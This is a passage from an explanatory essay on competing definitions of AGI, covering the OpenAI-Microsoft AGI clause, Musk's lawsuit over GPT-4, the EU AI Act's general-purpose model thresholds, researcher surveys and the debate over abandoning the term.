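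Companies have several purposes at once, and OpenAI has used several definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter refers to economically valuable work. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it described an AGI as a system that could master a field to "the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. In a court filing of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) shortened this to AI "with the ability to outperform humans". A system that did most office jobs slightly better than the usual employee might satisfy the charter but not the announcement, and the court filing's wording is too brief to determine whether it would qualify. A contract that depends on AGI needs a clear threshold, but mission statements don't, and loose wording is common in them, so these differences aren't good evidence of a strategy.

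### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The 2019 investment came with such a contract. The software developer Simon Willison traces its history in a blog post, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, and according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened.

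The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which matches the charter's except that the plural "systems" became "a highly autonomous system". Read strictly, the singular might exclude a collection of unconnected services, but one system can still contain many models, so the contract did not require a single model. It also included no method for measuring "most economically valuable work".

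A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold of about $100 billion. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. It said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the requirement to outperform people. Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, refers instead to a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI" based on profits. The reports agree that part of the deal depended on the ability to make a very large profit.

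This test makes sense as a contract term, though it would be absurd as a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and the test let Microsoft keep its rights at least until the technology could earn enough to pay those returns in full. The figure was based on what OpenAI owed its investors, not on an estimate of what a general intelligence would earn.

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI. In a second joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the verification process had not changed. Neither statement gives the definition. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI.

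| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
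| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has exclusive rights to the API until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

(An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

The April statement does not mention AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause has ended. The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. Both are probably right, since the exclusive rights and the payments no longer depend on AGI. But the statement does not mention the research rights, so outsiders can't rule out that the panel still has a role there.

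Under the October 2025 agreement, an early verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI had a financial reason to favour a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft a stricter one. The executives' intentions are much less certain than these incentives. Futurism relays claims from unnamed sources that some at Microsoft had always considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", and that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that outperformed advanced human programmers. Fortune also reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI made no public declaration of AGI while the clause was in force. Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI, four months after its payments to Microsoft had stopped depending on whether it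 had.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

On 29 February 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning a promise to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and asked the California court to rule that it was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing.

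Musk's complaint describes AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, "like a human". His evidence was mainly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on a sommelier exam. Musk also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. "Incomplete" hurts his case, since the question was whether OpenAI had already built an AGI. Kokotajlo's looser sense of the term would support Musk, but GPT-4 later scored only 27% under *A Definition of AGI*, and the exams Musk cited don't test whether a model can retain a new skill.

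Musk had launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023, so he stood to gain if OpenAI's main partner lost its licence. He had also warned about AGI for years before that. The public record does not show whether his commercial interest or his concern about AGI counted for more.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024). In June 2024 Musk withdrew it, a day before a judge was to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it. TechCentral's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that his lawyers gave no reason. On 5 August Musk filed a new complaint in federal court, accusing OpenAI's leaders of using a non-profit to attract his money while planning to profit from the technology. Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that emails between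 the founders amounted to an express contract. She let Musk continue with claims of fraud and of a contract implied by the parties' conduct.

By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was about a charity's promises. KTVU's *Live updates* lists the claims against OpenAI as breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The Information observed that AGI was present throughout the trial but was not discussed directly. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. Altman did testify that Microsoft could commercialise AGI only to the extent that OpenAI did so itself or with other partners, and that if OpenAI held something back for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either.

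On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates for the three counts between August 2021 and August 2022. The verdict therefore depended on events before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and did not address whether GPT-4 was an AGI. Musk said he would appeal. Even the ruling he first asked for would have settled the meaning of "AGI" only in one company's licence, leaving open how scientists should define it.

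### A legal definition without a human standard

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids the dispute by regulating "general-purpose AI models". Article 3 defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other products. The definition applies however a company sells the model, but excludes models that developers use only for research before release. "Competently" sets some standard of skill, but the definition does not use human performance as a benchmark or require the model to learn after training.

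Since August 2025, companies that release such models in the EU have had to document how the models work, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are lighter for openly released models. No official has to decide whether a model is an AGI before these duties apply.

"Significant generality" is still vague, so regulators use the scale of training as a rough guide. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and the model can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations needed is

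$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights would reach the figure after about 17 trillion tokens. One with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well above it. At $10^{25}$ operations, the Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents.

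Training compute is a poor measure of breadth, and the Commission allows for exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing power its developers used to train it. The specialist and each part of the bundle are also too narrow to meet the definition. The frozen model and the network at the centre of the equipped model clearly meet it.

The EU leaves out a model's ability to learn after release, as the example of the quick learner shows. That system is small, was trained on little data and can do almost nothing at release, so the duties would probably not apply to it. A few months later it might be able to do almost any job. No such system exists, and a law written for products already on sale can reasonably leave it out for now. But if developers found a way for models to acquire lasting skills after deployment, an assessment made at release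 would be a much poorer guide to what a model could eventually do.

### What researchers expect from current methods

The best-known survey on whether current methods can lead to AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025 its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research published the answers of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

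The 475 respondents chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of AI researchers as a whole by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about four percentage points. Researchers at the companies building the largest models, for example, may think differently. The question is also ambiguous, because in early 2025 "current approaches" might have meant only larger language models trained on more text, or it might have included the new models that reason at length before answering. Someone could doubt the larger models and still have high hopes for the reasoning models.

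The survey also predates the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, which might have changed some minds about how well language models handle unfamiliar problems. Anyone who thinks AGI requires lasting changes to the weights would have had less reason to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey is newer, but its median date of 2050 doesn't show which methods respondents expect to succeed. A respondent could expect AGI in 2050 because they think scaling will work slowly, or because they think it will fail and another method will take decades.

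Forecasts in an earlier survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the future of the field (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. A survey question that mentions only "AGI" leaves even more room for this kind of effect.

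The AAAI panel asked respondents to choose between two priorities, which they could do without agreeing on what AGI is. Of the respondents, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

### Why the disagreement has grown

One explanation is that the concept was always incoherent and better systems have merely exposed this. Gopnik's claim that general intelligence does not exist implies this, as does the proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered an explanation less damaging to the concept, arguing that any vague destination looks less clear as one gets close.

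A traveller 200 miles from London can say she is going there, and know which way to drive, without deciding where the city begins. Near its edge, whether she has arrived depends on whether she takes the boundary to be a sign, a motorway or a change of postcode.

A simple model makes the difference between the two explanations easier to test. Suppose everyone has a threshold for AGI on a single scale of ability, and let $F$ be the share of people whose threshold a given system has passed. The chance that two people picked at random disagree about the system is

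$$D = 2F(1-F)$$

$D$ is about 4% when a weak system satisfies 2% of people, 50% when a system satisfies half of them, and about 4% again when a system satisfies 98%. So if Irving is right, people should disagree most about systems somewhere in the middle, and less as systems improve further. If the concept is incoherent, people should also disagree about the extreme cases.

The definitions compared earlier mostly agree on which systems count as AGI. They all exclude a chess engine, for example, which hardly anyone thinks is an AGI. They disagree about the frozen and equipped models, which are the cases closest to what companies now sell. Gubrud's definition and Legg and Hutter's are very different, but no machine came near to satisfying either when they were written, so nobody had to choose between them.

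Irving's explanation covers only some of the disagreement. Growing closeness to AGI explains why people argue more about *how much* skill or breadth is enough. The disputes over lasting learning and joint training exist because people use one word for different things, and better models alone will not end them. Suppose 30% of people insist that a model must retain new skills in its weights. A frozen model could then improve at every task without ever satisfying more than 70%, and the chance of disagreement would stay at 42%. Feser's objection would also remain, since no level of performance would persuade him. These differences don't make the term incoherent, because each of those definitions is clear enough to apply, at least in principle, once someone has chosen it.

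### Dropping the term or keeping it

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers put off deciding what a system should be general for, along with difficult engineering and social choices. They also warn of a "goal lottery", in which a goal attracts money and attention because of incentives or luck instead of merit. One of the co-authors, Leif Hancox-Li, also co-wrote the essay against unification in machine learning.

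The AGI clause illustrates the first trap, because two companies signed a contract that used the word and then kept revising how it would apply. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, with other disciplines and communities having a larger role in choosing them. They object to AGI as the field's overriding aim, so people could still use the word in other ways.

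Sam Altman's objection is more practical. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it in different ways and because a definition based on the share of work that AI can do shifts as work changes. The second problem is a weakness in the charter's wording, as the example of the farm machines showed. Altman's argument holds up, although his company had a stake in how people understood the term because its contract with Microsoft still depended on AGI at the time.

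In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei called AGI an imprecise term burdened with hype and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. His description of it included ability beyond that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and it allowed for several interacting models. That description makes the essay clear, since the phrase "powerful AI" is at least as vague as "AGI". If the phrase became popular, people would soon use it for many different things.

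The main argument for keeping the term "artificial general intelligence" is that a replacement would lose the term's history and would still need a definition. "General" also still marks the contrast with narrow AI that people needed in the 1990s. A reader who has never heard of sample efficiency can understand the idea of a machine that can do most of what people can.

A promise by OpenAI also depends on the term. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If people abandon the term because it is vague, nobody can hold OpenAI to that promise. Enforcing it would require an agreed test and someone other than OpenAI to apply it.

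Neither side's argument supports using "AGI" without explanation where money or legal duties depend on it. The EU wrote its own definition and chose a measurable indicator, while OpenAI and Microsoft ended up using fixed dates. In research and public debate, a writer can keep the word and add what she means by it. Saying only that "Astra is an AGI" starts an argument about vocabulary, while someone could test the claim that Astra can do many kinds of mental work but loses what it learns when its notes are gone.
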